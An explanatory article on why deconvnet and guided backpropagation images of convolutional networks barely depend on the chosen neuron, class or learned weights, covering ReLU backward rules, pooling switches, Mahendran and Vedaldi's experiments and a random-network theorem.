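# Why deconvnet and guided backpropagation images depend so little on what a network has learned

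## How the backward pictures are made

Deconvnet (2013) and guided backpropagation (2014) are methods for making pictures of what goes on inside an image classifier. Each sends a signal from a single neuron backward through the layers to the pixels and displays the result as an image. The images are crisp. In a picture of a dog, for example, the eyes and nose stand out and the background fades. For some years researchers thought these images showed the pattern that the neuron detects. From 2016 on, other researchers found that the image hardly changes when they select another neuron or class, and that a network with random weights also produces a recognizable picture. Much of the explanation lies in how the signal passes backward through a simple operation called the ReLU.

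### The classifier

The classifiers are convolutional networks, which are built from filters. A filter is a small grid of numbers called weights. The network lays a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products, plus a constant. The sum is large when the patch resembles the filter and below zero when it resembles the filter's negative. The network then moves the filter by a pixel or more and repeats the calculation, so each filter produces a grid of sums, one for each position of the filter.

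The ReLU (rectified linear unit) then keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Each number in the resulting grid is the output of one neuron, and the whole grid is a feature map. Many networks then apply max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of the map (often 2 by 2 or 3 by 3). This leaves a smaller map, and the next layer runs its own filters over all the maps of the layer below.

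Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used an eight-layer network typical of the period. Its first layer passes 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels over a 224 by 224 colour image in steps of two pixels. After the ReLU and pooling, 96 maps of 55 by 55 numbers remain. Four more convolutional layers follow, and the last outputs 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 numbers to two fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs. The final layer gives one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Training on 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes (the ImageNet 2012 set) determined all the weights.

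A neuron in the lowest layer of this network depends only on a window of 7 by 7 pixels. The windows are larger in higher layers, and a logit depends on the whole image. A neuron's window is called its receptive field, and every backward picture made from that neuron is blank outside it.

### From one neuron back to the pixels

In a network with a single layer and no ReLU, it is easy to tell which pixels made a logit large. The logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, and each pixel's weight is the amount the logit rises when that pixel rises by one. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) extended this idea to deep networks. Near a given image, a deep network behaves approximately like a weighted sum whose weights are the derivatives of the logit with respect to each pixel. The gradient map shows these derivatives as an image. For colour images, Simonyan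 and colleagues took the largest absolute value among the three colour channels at each pixel. They used the logit rather than the probability because the probability of a class can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

Backpropagation computes all these derivatives in one pass from the top down. It starts with a 1 at the chosen neuron and a 0 at every other neuron in that layer. Deconvnet starts with the neuron's actual output in place of the 1, which only rescales the final picture.

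The backward signal passes through a convolutional or fully connected layer along the same connections in reverse, with the same weights. If a neuron computes 2a − 3b and a backward signal of 5 reaches it, then 10 goes to a and −15 goes to b. If a value fed several neurons in the forward pass, the contributions it receives from them are added. For a convolutional layer, this means running the same filter, flipped vertically and horizontally, over the backward signal, an operation often called deconvolution. This step uses nothing stored from the forward pass. Negative weights can make the signal negative, and the methods differ in how they treat negative values at the next ReLU. Simonyan and colleagues compared deconvnet with backpropagation operation by operation and found that they differ only at the ReLU.

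### Three rules at the ReLU

Here x is the number that entered a ReLU on the forward pass, R is the backward signal that reaches the ReLU from above, and T is the signal that continues downward. 1[…] is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) define the rules in essentially this form in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. The last column applies the rules to four neurons with x = (2, −1, 3, −2) and R = (−1, 4, 5, −3).

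| Method | Rule | T in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | T = R · 1[x > 0] | (−1, 0, 5, 0) |
| Deconvnet | T = R · 1[R > 0] | (0, 4, 5, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | T = R · 1[x > 0] · 1[R > 0] | (0, 0, 5, 0) |

The neuron with x = 2 had its ReLU on, and its signal of −1 means that increasing x would lower the score. The gradient map keeps this signal, but deconvnet and guided backpropagation set it to zero because it is negative. The neuron with x = −1 had its ReLU off. A small change in x would leave its output at zero, so the derivative is zero, but deconvnet still passes on the full 4 because its rule does not use x. Guided backpropagation passes on only the 5, where the ReLU was on and the signal was positive.

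The ReLU mask is the pattern of ones and zeros that 1[x > 0] produces across a layer. Multiplying R by 1[R > 0] applies a ReLU to the returning signal, so this step is called the backward ReLU. Of these two operations, the gradient map uses only the mask, deconvnet uses only the backward ReLU, and guided backpropagation uses both.

Only the gradient map is a derivative of the network's output. Suppose a network's only pixel has value 1 and feeds two neurons, each with weight 1, and the score is twice the output of neuron A minus three times the output of neuron B. The derivative is 2 − 3 = −1, so raising the pixel lowers the score. In deconvnet and guided backpropagation, the backward ReLU removes the −3 at neuron B, so both methods give +2, which has the wrong sign. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) acknowledge in *Striving for Simplicity*, which introduced guided backpropagation,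 that the two methods "do not compute a true gradient but rather an imputed version".

For a whole layer the rules take a compact matrix form, which Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, use in their analysis. Let W be the weights of the layer as a matrix, Wᵀ its transpose, M a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every ReLU that was on, r the backward signal at the layer's output, and r′ the signal that goes to the layer below:

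- gradient map: r′ = Wᵀ M r
- deconvnet: r′ = Wᵀ max(r, 0)
- guided backpropagation: r′ = Wᵀ max(M r, 0)

Repeating the step down to the pixels gives the picture. With the gradient rule, the whole backward pass is a product of matrices, so it is linear in the signal at the top. For example, the map for the sum of two logits is the sum of their maps. Sixt and colleagues note that a backward ReLU breaks this linearity, because a negative number that it sets to zero in one pass might have cancelled a positive number from another.

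In deconvnet and guided backpropagation, the signal that reaches each first-layer filter is never negative, so every picture is a sum of first-layer filters, each at its own place in the image and multiplied by zero or a positive number. The gradient map is a sum of the same filters, but its multipliers can be positive or negative. A guided backpropagation picture still contains negative values, because no ReLU is applied between the first-layer filters and the pixels.

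*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which used a variant of guided backpropagation to explain its own network, gives a more intuitive reading of the guided rule. A pixel stands out only if there is a path from it up to the chosen neuron along which every ReLU was on and every derivative was positive. The map therefore shows evidence for the neuron's output and leaves out evidence against it. But in a network with hundreds of filters in each layer, an enormous number of paths lead up from any one pixel, so the requirement that at least one of them be positive all the way is probably weaker than it sounds.

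### Pooling switches

Max pooling poses a different problem in the backward pass because it discards most of its inputs. Suppose a 2 by 2 neighbourhood has 1 and 7 in its upper row and 3 and 2 in its lower row. Pooling keeps the 7. When a backward signal of 5 arrives, it has to go to one of the four positions. During the forward pass, the program recorded that the upper right position held the largest value, and this record is called the pooling switch. The 5 therefore goes to the upper right, and the other three positions get 0.

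The derivative also sends the signal only to the position of the largest value, because no other value affected the output, so the gradient map, deconvnet and guided backpropagation agree at this step. Where neighbourhoods overlap, as they do in Zeiler and Fergus's network, one position can hold the largest value in several of them, and it then receives the sum of their signals. Without the switches, which record these positions, a program has to place the signal by a fixed convention. Mahendran and Vedaldi tried the centre of each neighbourhood in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, their 2016 study of this family of methods.

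A switch records where the largest value in a pooling window was, but not the value itself. A mask records even less, only whether each neuron was active. Together they make up the forward-pass record, which Mahendran and Vedaldi call bottleneck information. The gradient map and guided backpropagation use both switches and masks, while deconvnet uses only the switches.

The photograph affects the backward pass only through the recorded masks and switches, apart from the overall brightness in deconvnet's case. The filters are the same for every photograph, so without the masks and switches, the picture for a given neuron would be the same whatever image went in. Springenberg and colleagues used this for the lowest three layers of their network, where they ran a deconvnet without switches to get pictures that don't depend on any particular image. When switches are used, the picture does depend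 on the image. Zeiler and Fergus recognized this from the beginning, writing that a picture made from a single neuron "resembles a small piece of the original input image" because the switch settings are peculiar to that image.

### Where the methods came from

In 2013 convolutional networks had just begun to win image-recognition contests, and nobody had a good explanation for their success. Zeiler and Fergus complained that without one, designing better networks came down to trial and error. Researchers could view the first layer's filters as images, but had few ways to examine higher layers. Deconvolutional networks had already been used for learning without labels, and Zeiler and Fergus used them to examine a trained network. They picked a strongly active neuron and set all other neurons in its layer to zero. Then, layer by layer down to the pixels, they undid the pooling with the switches,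 applied a ReLU, and ran the flipped filters. They included the backward ReLU because feature maps are never negative, so a valid reconstruction of one should not be negative either. That reason concerns how a reconstruction should look and has no bearing on how much each pixel influenced the neuron.

For each feature map, Zeiler and Fergus printed the pictures from its nine strongest activations next to the corresponding patches of the photographs, and they interpreted the progression across layers as a hierarchy of features. They also used the pictures to improve the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet contest. They saw that its first-layer filters covered little of the middle frequencies and that its second layer had artefacts. They shrank the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 to 7 by 7 pixels and the step from four pixels to two, and classification improved. This is evidence that looking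 inside a network can help, but it comes from the bottom two layers, and first-layer filters can be displayed without a backward pass.

Simonyan and colleagues, at Oxford, published the gradient map about a month later for a different purpose, locating the object in an image. They used the map to seed a segmentation program and entered the result in the 2013 ImageNet localization contest. Its error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. That was respectable for a method trained only on class labels, without object outlines or bounding boxes.

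Springenberg and colleagues developed guided backpropagation after deconvnet failed to produce sharp, recognizable structure for the higher layers of their network, which had no max pooling and therefore no switches. They put the ReLU masks back in and kept the backward ReLU, arguing that it blocks the signal from neurons that lower the activity of the neuron under study. To compare the methods fairly, they then inserted 2 by 2 pooling into the trained network, which supplied switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while deconvnet failed completely without them. Because the late insertion might have put deconvnet at a disadvantage, they repeated the comparison on a network that had max pooling from the start, and guided backpropagation still gave cleaner pictures. They suggested that the pattern of active ReLUs in a sense substitutes for the switches.

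Gradient maps look like noise next to these pictures, so it is understandable that people preferred the pictures. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) compared several methods and judged guided backpropagation the sharpest at showing the features important for a classification. They then applied it to four well-known networks with error rates between 41.8% and 23.4%, and observed that the networks with lower error had more sharply focused features. Inferring this from the images is sound only if their sharpness comes from what the network has learned.

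According to *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025), methods with altered backward rules do well in tests that delete the highest-scoring pixels and check whether the prediction changes. Zheng, Sang and Xu think these results and the striking pictures together led people to believe that the methods reveal how a network reaches its decision.

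### Insensitive to what?

The later criticism concerns three separate failures that are easy to confuse. A method is neuron-insensitive if its picture hardly changes when we select a different neuron for the same image. It is class-insensitive if the picture hardly changes when we select the logit of a different class. It is weight-insensitive if the picture hardly changes when we replace the network's learned weights with random numbers.

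Mahendran and Vedaldi showed neuron-insensitivity by comparing pictures for different neurons side by side. Nie and colleagues measured class-insensitivity in VGG-16, a widely used sixteen-layer network. For each of 10,000 images, they computed the distance between the pictures for two randomly chosen logits. On average, this distance was much larger for gradient maps than for deconvnet or guided backpropagation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested weight-insensitivity in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by randomizing networks layer by layer, and found that guided backpropagation pictures stayed the same while gradient maps changed. Failing this test has become the standard criticism of guided backpropagation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a recent taxonomy of attribution methods, uses guided backpropagation as its example of how altering the backward rule can lead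 to a failed sanity check.

A logit is a neuron in the network's top layer, so class-insensitivity is neuron-insensitivity in that layer. A class-insensitive method might still produce different pictures for different neurons in a middle layer. A change in the picture's position alone should be discounted, because neurons at different places in the same feature map have different receptive fields.

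The gradient map best illustrates that a method can have one of these failures without another. It passes the weight-randomization test of Adebayo and colleagues, but in Mahendran and Vedaldi's comparison it, too, barely changed when they selected a different neuron, even at the logits. This seems to conflict with the large class differences that Nie and colleagues measured. The two groups used different networks, and Mahendran and Vedaldi judged printed pictures by eye, while Nie and colleagues averaged numerical distances over thousands of images. These differences may explain part of the disagreement.

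The experiments also differ in what they hold fixed. Selecting another neuron or class changes only where the backward signal starts. The image, the weights and the forward-pass record of masks and switches stay the same. Randomizing the whole network changes both the filters and the record, so if the picture survives, the learned record cannot be what preserved it. Randomizing only the last layer changes much less. The backward signal for a class begins as that class's row of last-layer weights, so choosing another class replaces that row with another learned row, and randomizing the last layer replaces it with a random one. If a method gives every class the same picture, randomizing the last layer should therefore leave the picture unchanged too, and Sixt and colleagues found that this is true of guided backpropagation.

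## The 2016 experiment: selecting another neuron while keeping the forward-pass record

The most direct way to test whether a backward picture characterizes a neuron is to select a different neuron for the same photograph and see whether the picture changes. Mahendran and Vedaldi did this in a study they presented at the European Conference on Computer Vision in October 2016. Zeiler and Fergus's procedure had made the question easy to overlook, because they first searched a large collection for the photographs that excited a neuron most, then ran the backward pass on those. If a neuron responds to dog faces, the search finds photographs of dog faces, and a backward pass that only traced their outlines would produce dog faces too.

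### Two inputs to one picture

Mahendran and Vedaldi write the picture as a function of two inputs, φ†(e, r), with the filters as fixed parts of the function. The selector e has one number for each neuron in the starting layer, 1 for the selected neuron and 0 for all others. The other input, r, is the forward-pass record of masks and switches. The selector specifies the neuron directly, while the record carries information about it indirectly, because it comes from a photograph that excites the neuron strongly. If the picture looks right for the neuron, either input could be the reason. To separate their effects, one has to hold r fixed and vary e.

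Others had noticed part of the problem. Springenberg and colleagues wrote in 2014 that deconvnet "does *not* directly visualize learned features", because it takes its switches from a forward pass. They thought this was unavoidable in higher layers, where a neuron responds to so many variants of a pattern that no single image excites it best. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) said that in a network without pooling, and so without switches, deconvnet shows average features and cannot explain the response to a single image.

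The choice of neuron carries far less information than the forward-pass record. Selecting one of 1,000 logits takes about ten bits. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the first pooling layer alone has 96 × 55 × 55 = 290,400 switches, while the photograph has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values. If a filter responds to vertical edges, each of its switches marks where in a small neighbourhood the photograph best matched such an edge. Together, the switches from all the filters across the image come close to tracing the photograph's outlines.

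Masks are cruder, with only one bit per neuron. But each bit rules out every image that would have put the neuron's weighted sum on the other side of zero, and many such bits together can narrow the possibilities a great deal. *From Bits to Images* (2012) demonstrates this outside neural networks by rebuilding image patches from descriptors that keep only one bit for each measured difference within the patch. So r plausibly contains enough information to redraw much of a photograph. Whether a given backward pass uses that information depends heavily on the rule at the ReLU.

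### Eight ways to run a network backward

Mahendran and Vedaldi considered two ways to undo max pooling: send the signal to the position recorded in the switch, or always send it to the centre of the neighbourhood. They also considered four ways to undo a ReLU: apply the mask, apply a backward ReLU, apply both, or pass the signal on unchanged. Three of the eight combinations were already known methods.

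| Undoing pooling | Mask and backward ReLU | Backward ReLU only | Mask only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With switches | Guided backpropagation | Deconvnet | Gradient map | no name |
| To the centre | no name | no name | no name | no name |

The 2016 paper calls the gradient map SaliNet and the hybrid at the upper left DeSaliNet. DeSaliNet uses the ReLU rule of guided backpropagation, and Mahendran (2018) calls it guided backpropagation in *Self-Supervised Learning Using Motion and Visualizing Convolutional Neural Networks*, the doctoral thesis that retells the study. The combination at the lower right uses nothing from the photograph.

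They ran all eight versions on a photograph of a trilobite, starting from the most active neuron in the last pooling layer of VGG-16. (The paper's text names AlexNet here, but its caption and the thesis name VGG-16.) Only the four versions with a backward ReLU recovered the edges of the object. The gradient map, which has no backward ReLU, was a fuzzy patch over the correct area. The thesis adds the same comparison for two more photographs.

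The switches made the pictures only slightly clearer, although the original account of deconvnet relied on them to preserve the structure of the image. With masks and a backward ReLU, the trilobite was easy to recognize even when the signal always went to the centre of each neighbourhood, and Mahendran and Vedaldi judged this picture arguably crisper than deconvnet's. They concluded that sharpness depends mainly on the backward ReLU, then on the masks, and only slightly on the switches.

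A backward ReLU restores edges because it controls their polarity (which side is dark and which is bright). For example, a filter with weights −1 and +1 on two neighbouring pixels responds when the left pixel is darker than the right. In the backward pass, the method multiplies the filter by the arriving signal and adds the result to the picture. A signal of 3 adds −3 on the left and +3 on the right, so the edge has the same polarity as in the photograph. A signal of −3 adds +3 and −3, which reverses the edge. In a gradient map, both signs occur side by side, and overlapping filters partly cancel. With a backward ReLU, the method either adds each filter in its original polarity or leaves it out.

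Because deconvnet doesn't use the masks, it can also add an edge filter where the photograph has no such edge. This probably causes some of the blur in its images.

Mahendran and Vedaldi's deconvnet pictures were also less sharp than those Zeiler and Fergus had published. They suspected this was because Zeiler and Fergus had used a modified version of AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest, but they could not obtain a copy of the modified network to check.

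### Changing the neuron

For the test of neuron selection they used standard AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. They ran a photograph of a house forward once and stored the masks and switches. Then they ran deconvnet, guided backpropagation and the gradient map from two depths. One was pool5, the output of the last pooling layer, where they looked at neurons in the centre of the image. The other was fc8, the final layer, whose neurons are the 1,000 logits. At each depth they tried three selectors:

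- the most active neuron
- another neuron, picked at random among those that yield a picture at all
- a random mixture, with a random non-negative number for every neuron in the layer

The pictures barely differed, and the differences were smallest at fc8. The mixture is the most informative of the three because its starting signal is made of random numbers and doesn't select any neuron, so the resulting picture doesn't show what any particular logit detects. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the picture depends mainly on r and that the methods "provide poor direct characterizations of neurons, particularly of deep ones".

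The condition on the second selector matters because a pool5 neuron that was off during the forward pass has a mask of zero just below it, so the gradient map and guided backpropagation give a blank picture for it. These two methods therefore distinguish neurons that were on from neurons that were off, but they don't distinguish among the neurons that were on, which are the ones a researcher would want to compare.

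The experiment supports the claim of neuron-insensitivity well for the crisp pictures from deconvnet and guided backpropagation, but the claim is doubtful for the gradient map. The paper prints the comparison for one photograph, with further examples in a supplement, and Mahendran and Vedaldi judged the similarity by eye, without giving a correlation or distance between the pictures. Judging by eye is reasonable for deconvnet and guided backpropagation, since one can see whether the same window frames and roof lines reappear. It is unreliable for gradient maps, because two noisy patterns over the same part of an image look alike even if their pixels have little in common. This may be why the gradient map looked insensitive here but not in the measurements of Nie and colleagues.

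AlexNet has normalization layers, which rescale a neuron's output according to the outputs of nearby neurons. Mahendran and Vedaldi used the true derivative of these layers for the gradient map, but passed the signal through unchanged for the other two methods. In the thesis, the two options make little difference for guided backpropagation, so this choice is unlikely to explain the result.

The area the pictures covered did grow visibly with depth, from a limited patch of the photograph at pool5 to all of it at fc8. Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute the patch to the receptive field, which depends on the sizes of filters and pooling windows and not on training, so it does not show which part of the scene the neuron had singled out. To check this, they made a picture from VGG-16 without any masks or switches, then made it again with random filters. The area covered did not depend on the learned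 weights. When they rescaled the brightness of a guided backpropagation picture, they also found a faint signal in its seemingly empty margins.

This random-filter comparison used no masks or switches and concerns only the extent of the picture, so it is not a weight-randomization test, although it resembles one. It does not show whether the masks and switches of a random network would preserve a recognizable image.

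For his thesis, Mahendran trained a network on motion in videos and wanted to see what its neurons had learned. He considered deconvnet, guided backpropagation and the gradient map but rejected them because, as the experiment had shown, the forward-pass record confounds their images of deep layers. He instead used methods such as activation maximization, which starts from noise and so has no photograph to copy. He writes that a newer method, Excitation Backprop, largely solves the lack of neuron specificity through a contrastive scheme, but that it is unclear how the scheme overcomes the influence of the record.

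### How much of the image is in the record

The selection test shows that the picture follows r, but it does not measure how much of the photograph r contains. To measure this, Mahendran and Vedaldi adapted a technique from *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015). Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a second network to rebuild photographs from the outputs of a single layer of AlexNet, minimizing the squared pixel error. When many different photographs could have produced the same outputs, the error is lowest if the second network returns their average, so whatever the layer has discarded comes out blurred.

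Dosovitskiy and Brox obtained images close to the original from the convolutional layers, with less fine detail from the higher ones. The error roughly doubled between the fifth convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer. Even from the last layer, the second network recovered the colours and the rough placement of large objects. It had no access to masks or switches, so the layer outputs themselves must contain a good part of the photograph.

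Mahendran and Vedaldi gave such inverse networks the record as an additional input. For each kind of record they trained the weights W of the inverse network to minimize the error

E(r) = min over W of ‖φ†(φ(x), r(x); W) − x‖²

where x is the photograph and φ(x) the output of the classifier. On photographs not used for training, masks and switches together gave an error 15% lower than switches alone and 46% lower than masks alone. Switches alone gave an error 36% lower than masks alone. If we set the error with masks alone at 100, the error with switches is 64 and the error with both is about 54.

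By this measure, switches contain more of the image than masks do, the reverse of their order in the comparison of eight architectures. The two findings are compatible because information can help a trained decoder but add little to the crispness of an untrained backward pass. An inverse network learns new weights that make the best use of whatever it receives, and its score depends on correct brightness and colour as well as outlines. Guided backpropagation uses the classifier's own filters in its backward pass, and the viewer judges how crisp the edges are.

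The percentages compare parts of the record with each other. Mahendran and Vedaldi do not report the error without any record, so we can't tell from their numbers how much the record adds to the layer outputs. Zhang, Lee and Lee (2016), in *Augmenting Supervised Neural Networks with Unsupervised Objectives for Large-scale Image Classification*, trained decoders for VGG-16 with the recorded switches and also with a fixed position in place of each switch, and got better reconstructions with the recorded switches. They concluded that even high layers keep nearly all the information in an image, except for the exact locations that max pooling discards, which the switches supply.

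*Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) contains an experiment even closer to the random mixture. It replaces the input of a trained decoder with random noise and keeps only the true switches of a photograph. The output is very noisy but shows rough object shapes, which confirms that switches alone carry the shapes of objects. The evidence about deconvnet is still indirect, because the decoder had learned from many photographs how to turn switches into images, and deconvnet receives no such training.

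### Location and polarity without intensity

Neither the switches nor the masks contain the intensity of any neuron's output. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare this to a property of the Fourier transform, which expresses an image as a sum of striped wave patterns. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its bright and dark stripes fall. If we replace the amplitudes with random numbers and keep the phases, the edges of the original image are still visible.

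Phase fixes both the location and the polarity of a wave. Changing the phase of A·cos(ωx + θ) by Δθ moves the wave by −Δθ/ω, and a change of π turns bright into dark. In a backward pass, the switches likewise fix the locations of the filters, and the backward ReLU fixes their polarity. The starting signal affects only how strongly each filter contributes, much as amplitude does. Mahendran and Vedaldi printed an image with randomized amplitudes next to deconvnet and guided backpropagation pictures made from random positive starting signals, and all three are edge drawings of the same scene.

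The analogy helps explain why a nearly arbitrary starting signal yields a recognizable picture. If every filter is in the right place with the right polarity, its exact strength matters little for the outlines. But it is still an analogy, and its only support is one visual comparison, with no derivation. The record alone also isn't sufficient, since the gradient map uses the same record as guided backpropagation and still loses the edges. Polarity comes from the backward ReLU, a rule that the method's designers chose.

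### Finding the object but not the class

Mahendran and Vedaldi's selection test seemed to contradict an earlier result. Simonyan and colleagues had shown that the gradient map of a logit locates the object in an image, which is puzzling if the map hardly depends on which class we select.

They answer that the record contains the object's location. Suppose a photograph shows a dog on a lawn, and consider four neurons in a high layer. The first two have receptive fields over the dog and are active, while the other two have receptive fields over the grass and are inactive. The backward signal reaches the four neurons as (3, 1, 2, 4) from the logit for "dog" and as (1, 2, 5, 1) from the logit for "teapot". The masks set the signal at the inactive neurons to zero, leaving (3, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 0, 0). Both pictures therefore highlight the dog, even though the second was computed for "teapot".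 Deconvnet doesn't apply the masks, so its signal also continues over the grass.

This matches what Mahendran and Vedaldi saw in pictures from the most active neurons. Gradient maps and guided backpropagation emphasized foreground objects such as people's faces, while deconvnet pictures from the logits were almost uniform across the scene. They conclude that finding the object requires masks in addition to switches. In the example, though, the surviving signals still differ in their proportions, 3 to 1 in one case and 1 to 2 in the other, so masks can explain why both pictures fall on the dog but not why they look so similar there.

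To measure how well backward pictures locate objects, Mahendran and Vedaldi used 4,276 ImageNet photographs in which Guillaumin and colleagues had outlined the foreground object. They ran the classifier on each photograph, selected the class with the highest logit, and made a backward picture. They then passed the picture to GrabCut, a program that starts with a rough guess at an object's position and uses the image's colours to look for its boundary. They used 98 other images with known outlines to choose the details of the procedure, and did no other training.

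For comparison, they also gave GrabCut a Gaussian blob, a bright spot that is the same for every photograph. The main score is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true objects divided by the area that either covers. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the correct label. All figures are percentages, and the blob's are the same in both halves of the table because it involves no network.

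| Guess given to GrabCut | IoU, AlexNet | IoU, VGG-16 | Pixel accuracy, AlexNet | Pixel accuracy, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 57.07 | 56.33 | 82.82 | 82.45 |
| Guided backpropagation | 55.57 | 56.25 | 82.31 | 83.29 |
| Deconvnet | 48.26 | 48.16 | 75.85 | 76.52 |
| Gaussian blob | 46.27 | 46.27 | 78.97 | 78.97 |

The gradient map and guided backpropagation clearly outperform the blob and come close to the 57.3% IoU of Guillaumin and colleagues, whose method also used bounding boxes for 60,000 training images. Deconvnet is about two points better than the blob in IoU but worse in pixel accuracy, so its pictures contain little usable information about where the object is.

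Guided backpropagation images look far crisper than the gradient map, but they produced slightly worse outlines on AlexNet and about equally good ones on VGG-16. Mahendran and Vedaldi suspect that GrabCut works better from a diffuse guess, because a picture that emphasizes edges can leave holes inside the object. The thesis also credits GrabCut for much of the blob baseline's surprisingly good score. A similar blob in the study by Guillaumin and colleagues reached only 24.0% IoU, though the thesis describes the newer one as broader. The gain from the backward picture is therefore best measured from the blob's 46%, and for the gradient map on AlexNet it is about eleven points.

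Only 215 of the 445 object categories in this dataset were among the 1,000 classes the networks had learned. For photographs from the other 230 categories, the highest logit often belongs to a class that is at best related to the object. Mahendran and Vedaldi take the good scores as a sign that the networks have learned what objects look like in general. The scores also suggest that the picture can show where the object is even when the selected class is wrong, although the published averages combine both groups of categories.

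However, the segmentation test does not measure how much the maps depend on the chosen class, because Mahendran and Vedaldi selected only the top class for each photograph. They could have measured this by repeating the test with a random logit. If the class hardly matters, the IoU should have stayed near 57% for the gradient map and 56% for guided backpropagation. A clear drop would have been evidence against their interpretation of the house pictures.

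## Why guided backpropagation redraws the image even with random weights

Guided backpropagation produces a recognizable copy of the input photograph even when the network has random weights and has learned nothing. The same network's gradient map looks like noise, as any backward picture from a random network would if it displayed the weights, which is what the comparison with a weighted sum of pixels suggests it does. Nie and colleagues explained the copying in 2018 with a theorem showing that, for a small random network with enough filters, the guided backpropagation picture of any logit is approximately the input image.

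Their network has no pooling and so no switches. The ReLU masks are all that the backward pass receives from the photograph.

### A network with one layer of random filters

The network consists of the image, one convolutional layer with a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that outputs the logits. The image x is a list of d numbers, and J overlapping patches y₁, …, y_J cover it. Each patch has p numbers, as many as a filter, so p is 27 for filters of 3 by 3 pixels with three colour channels. There are N filters, w₁, …, w_N. The product w·y is the weighted sum that filter w computes at patch y. For a chosen class, vᵢⱼ is the class weight that connects filter i at patch j to the logit:

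f(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ vᵢⱼ · max(wᵢ·yⱼ, 0)

Every filter weight and every class weight is an independent random number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c, so about half are negative.

In the backward pass, the signal that arrives at the neuron for filter i and patch j is simply vᵢⱼ. Guided backpropagation keeps it only if it is positive and the neuron was on, so all the filters together contribute

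gⱼ = Σᵢ max(vᵢⱼ, 0) · 1[wᵢ·yⱼ > 0] · wᵢ

at patch j. The gradient map has the same formula with vᵢⱼ in place of max(vᵢⱼ, 0). In this network, then, the two methods differ only in what they do with negative class weights.

### Adding up the filters that were on

An example with two pixels shows why the masks contain so much of the image. Suppose a patch is (3, 4), which we can draw as an arrow at an angle of 53.1°. The network has eight filters, all of length 1, which point in directions 45° apart. A filter has a positive product with the patch only if the angle between them is less than 90°, and four of the eight satisfy this:

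| Direction of the filter | Filter w | w·y |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | 3 |
| 45° | (0.71, 0.71) | 4.95 |
| 90° | (0, 1) | 4 |
| 135° | (−0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 |

The other four point in the opposite directions and have negative products, so their ReLUs are off. The four active filters sum to (1, 2.41), an arrow at 67.5°, which is 14° from the patch. This sum depends only on which products in the last column are positive, not on their sizes. With evenly spaced filters, the sum always points to the middle of the active group, so the error is at most half the spacing. With 360 filters one degree apart, the sum would be within half a degree of the patch.

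Random filters in many dimensions behave in the same way on average. To see this, split a filter into a part along the patch and a part perpendicular to it:

w = a·u + r, where u = y/‖y‖

Here ‖y‖ is the norm of the patch, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, so u is the patch scaled to length 1. Because w·y = a‖y‖, the sign of a alone determines whether the ReLU is on, and the mask does not depend on r at all. For every perpendicular part r, the opposite part −r is equally likely, so these parts average to zero. The number a is itself Gaussian with standard deviation c, and the mask removes its negative values. What remains has the average

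∫₀^∞ a · e^(−a²/2c²) / (c√(2π)) da = c/√(2π) ≈ 0.4c

The average contribution of a random filter at patch y, counting filters that were off as zero, is therefore

average of 1[w·y > 0] · w = c/√(2π) · y/‖y‖

This is the patch, up to a scale factor. The individual filters don't have to resemble it. With 27 weights per filter, a typical active filter lies about 81° from the patch, nearly a right angle, and would look like noise if printed. But all the active filters lean slightly towards the patch, while their perpendicular parts point in every direction and cancel when summed.

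### Why the class weights do not cancel the image

Each active filter still has to be multiplied by its class weight. In guided backpropagation the backward ReLU has removed the negative ones, and the average of max(v, 0) is again c/√(2π). In a random network the class weights are independent of the filters, so the two averages multiply. With N filters, the expected contribution at patch j is

N · c²/(2π) · yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖

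The chosen class does not appear in this expression. Another class has different weights, but the average is the same once the negative weights are removed. With 256 filters, for example, about 128 are active at a given patch, and about 64 of those also have a positive weight for the chosen class. A second class also uses about 64, roughly 32 of which it shares with the first. Although half the filters in each group are different, both sums point approximately along the patch.

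In the gradient map, the class weights keep their signs and average to zero. Their product with the active filters therefore also averages to zero, so the expected value does not contain the image. In the two-pixel example, let class A have the weights +1, −1, +1, −1 for the four active filters, in the order of the table, and let class B have the opposite weights.

| Method | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
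| Gradient map | (1, −0.41), 76° from the patch | (−1, 0.41), 104° from the patch |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1), 8° from the patch | (0, 1.41), 37° from the patch |

The gradients of the two classes are exact opposites, because any change that raises one logit lowers the other by the same amount. Neither gradient points along the patch. Guided backpropagation adds the filters at 0° and 90° for class A and those at 45° and 135° for class B, and both results stay fairly close to the patch. Over all sixteen ways to assign +1 and −1 to the four filters, the gradient averages to (0, 0), because each assignment has an opposite. The guided result averages to half the sum of the active filters, (0.5, 1.21).

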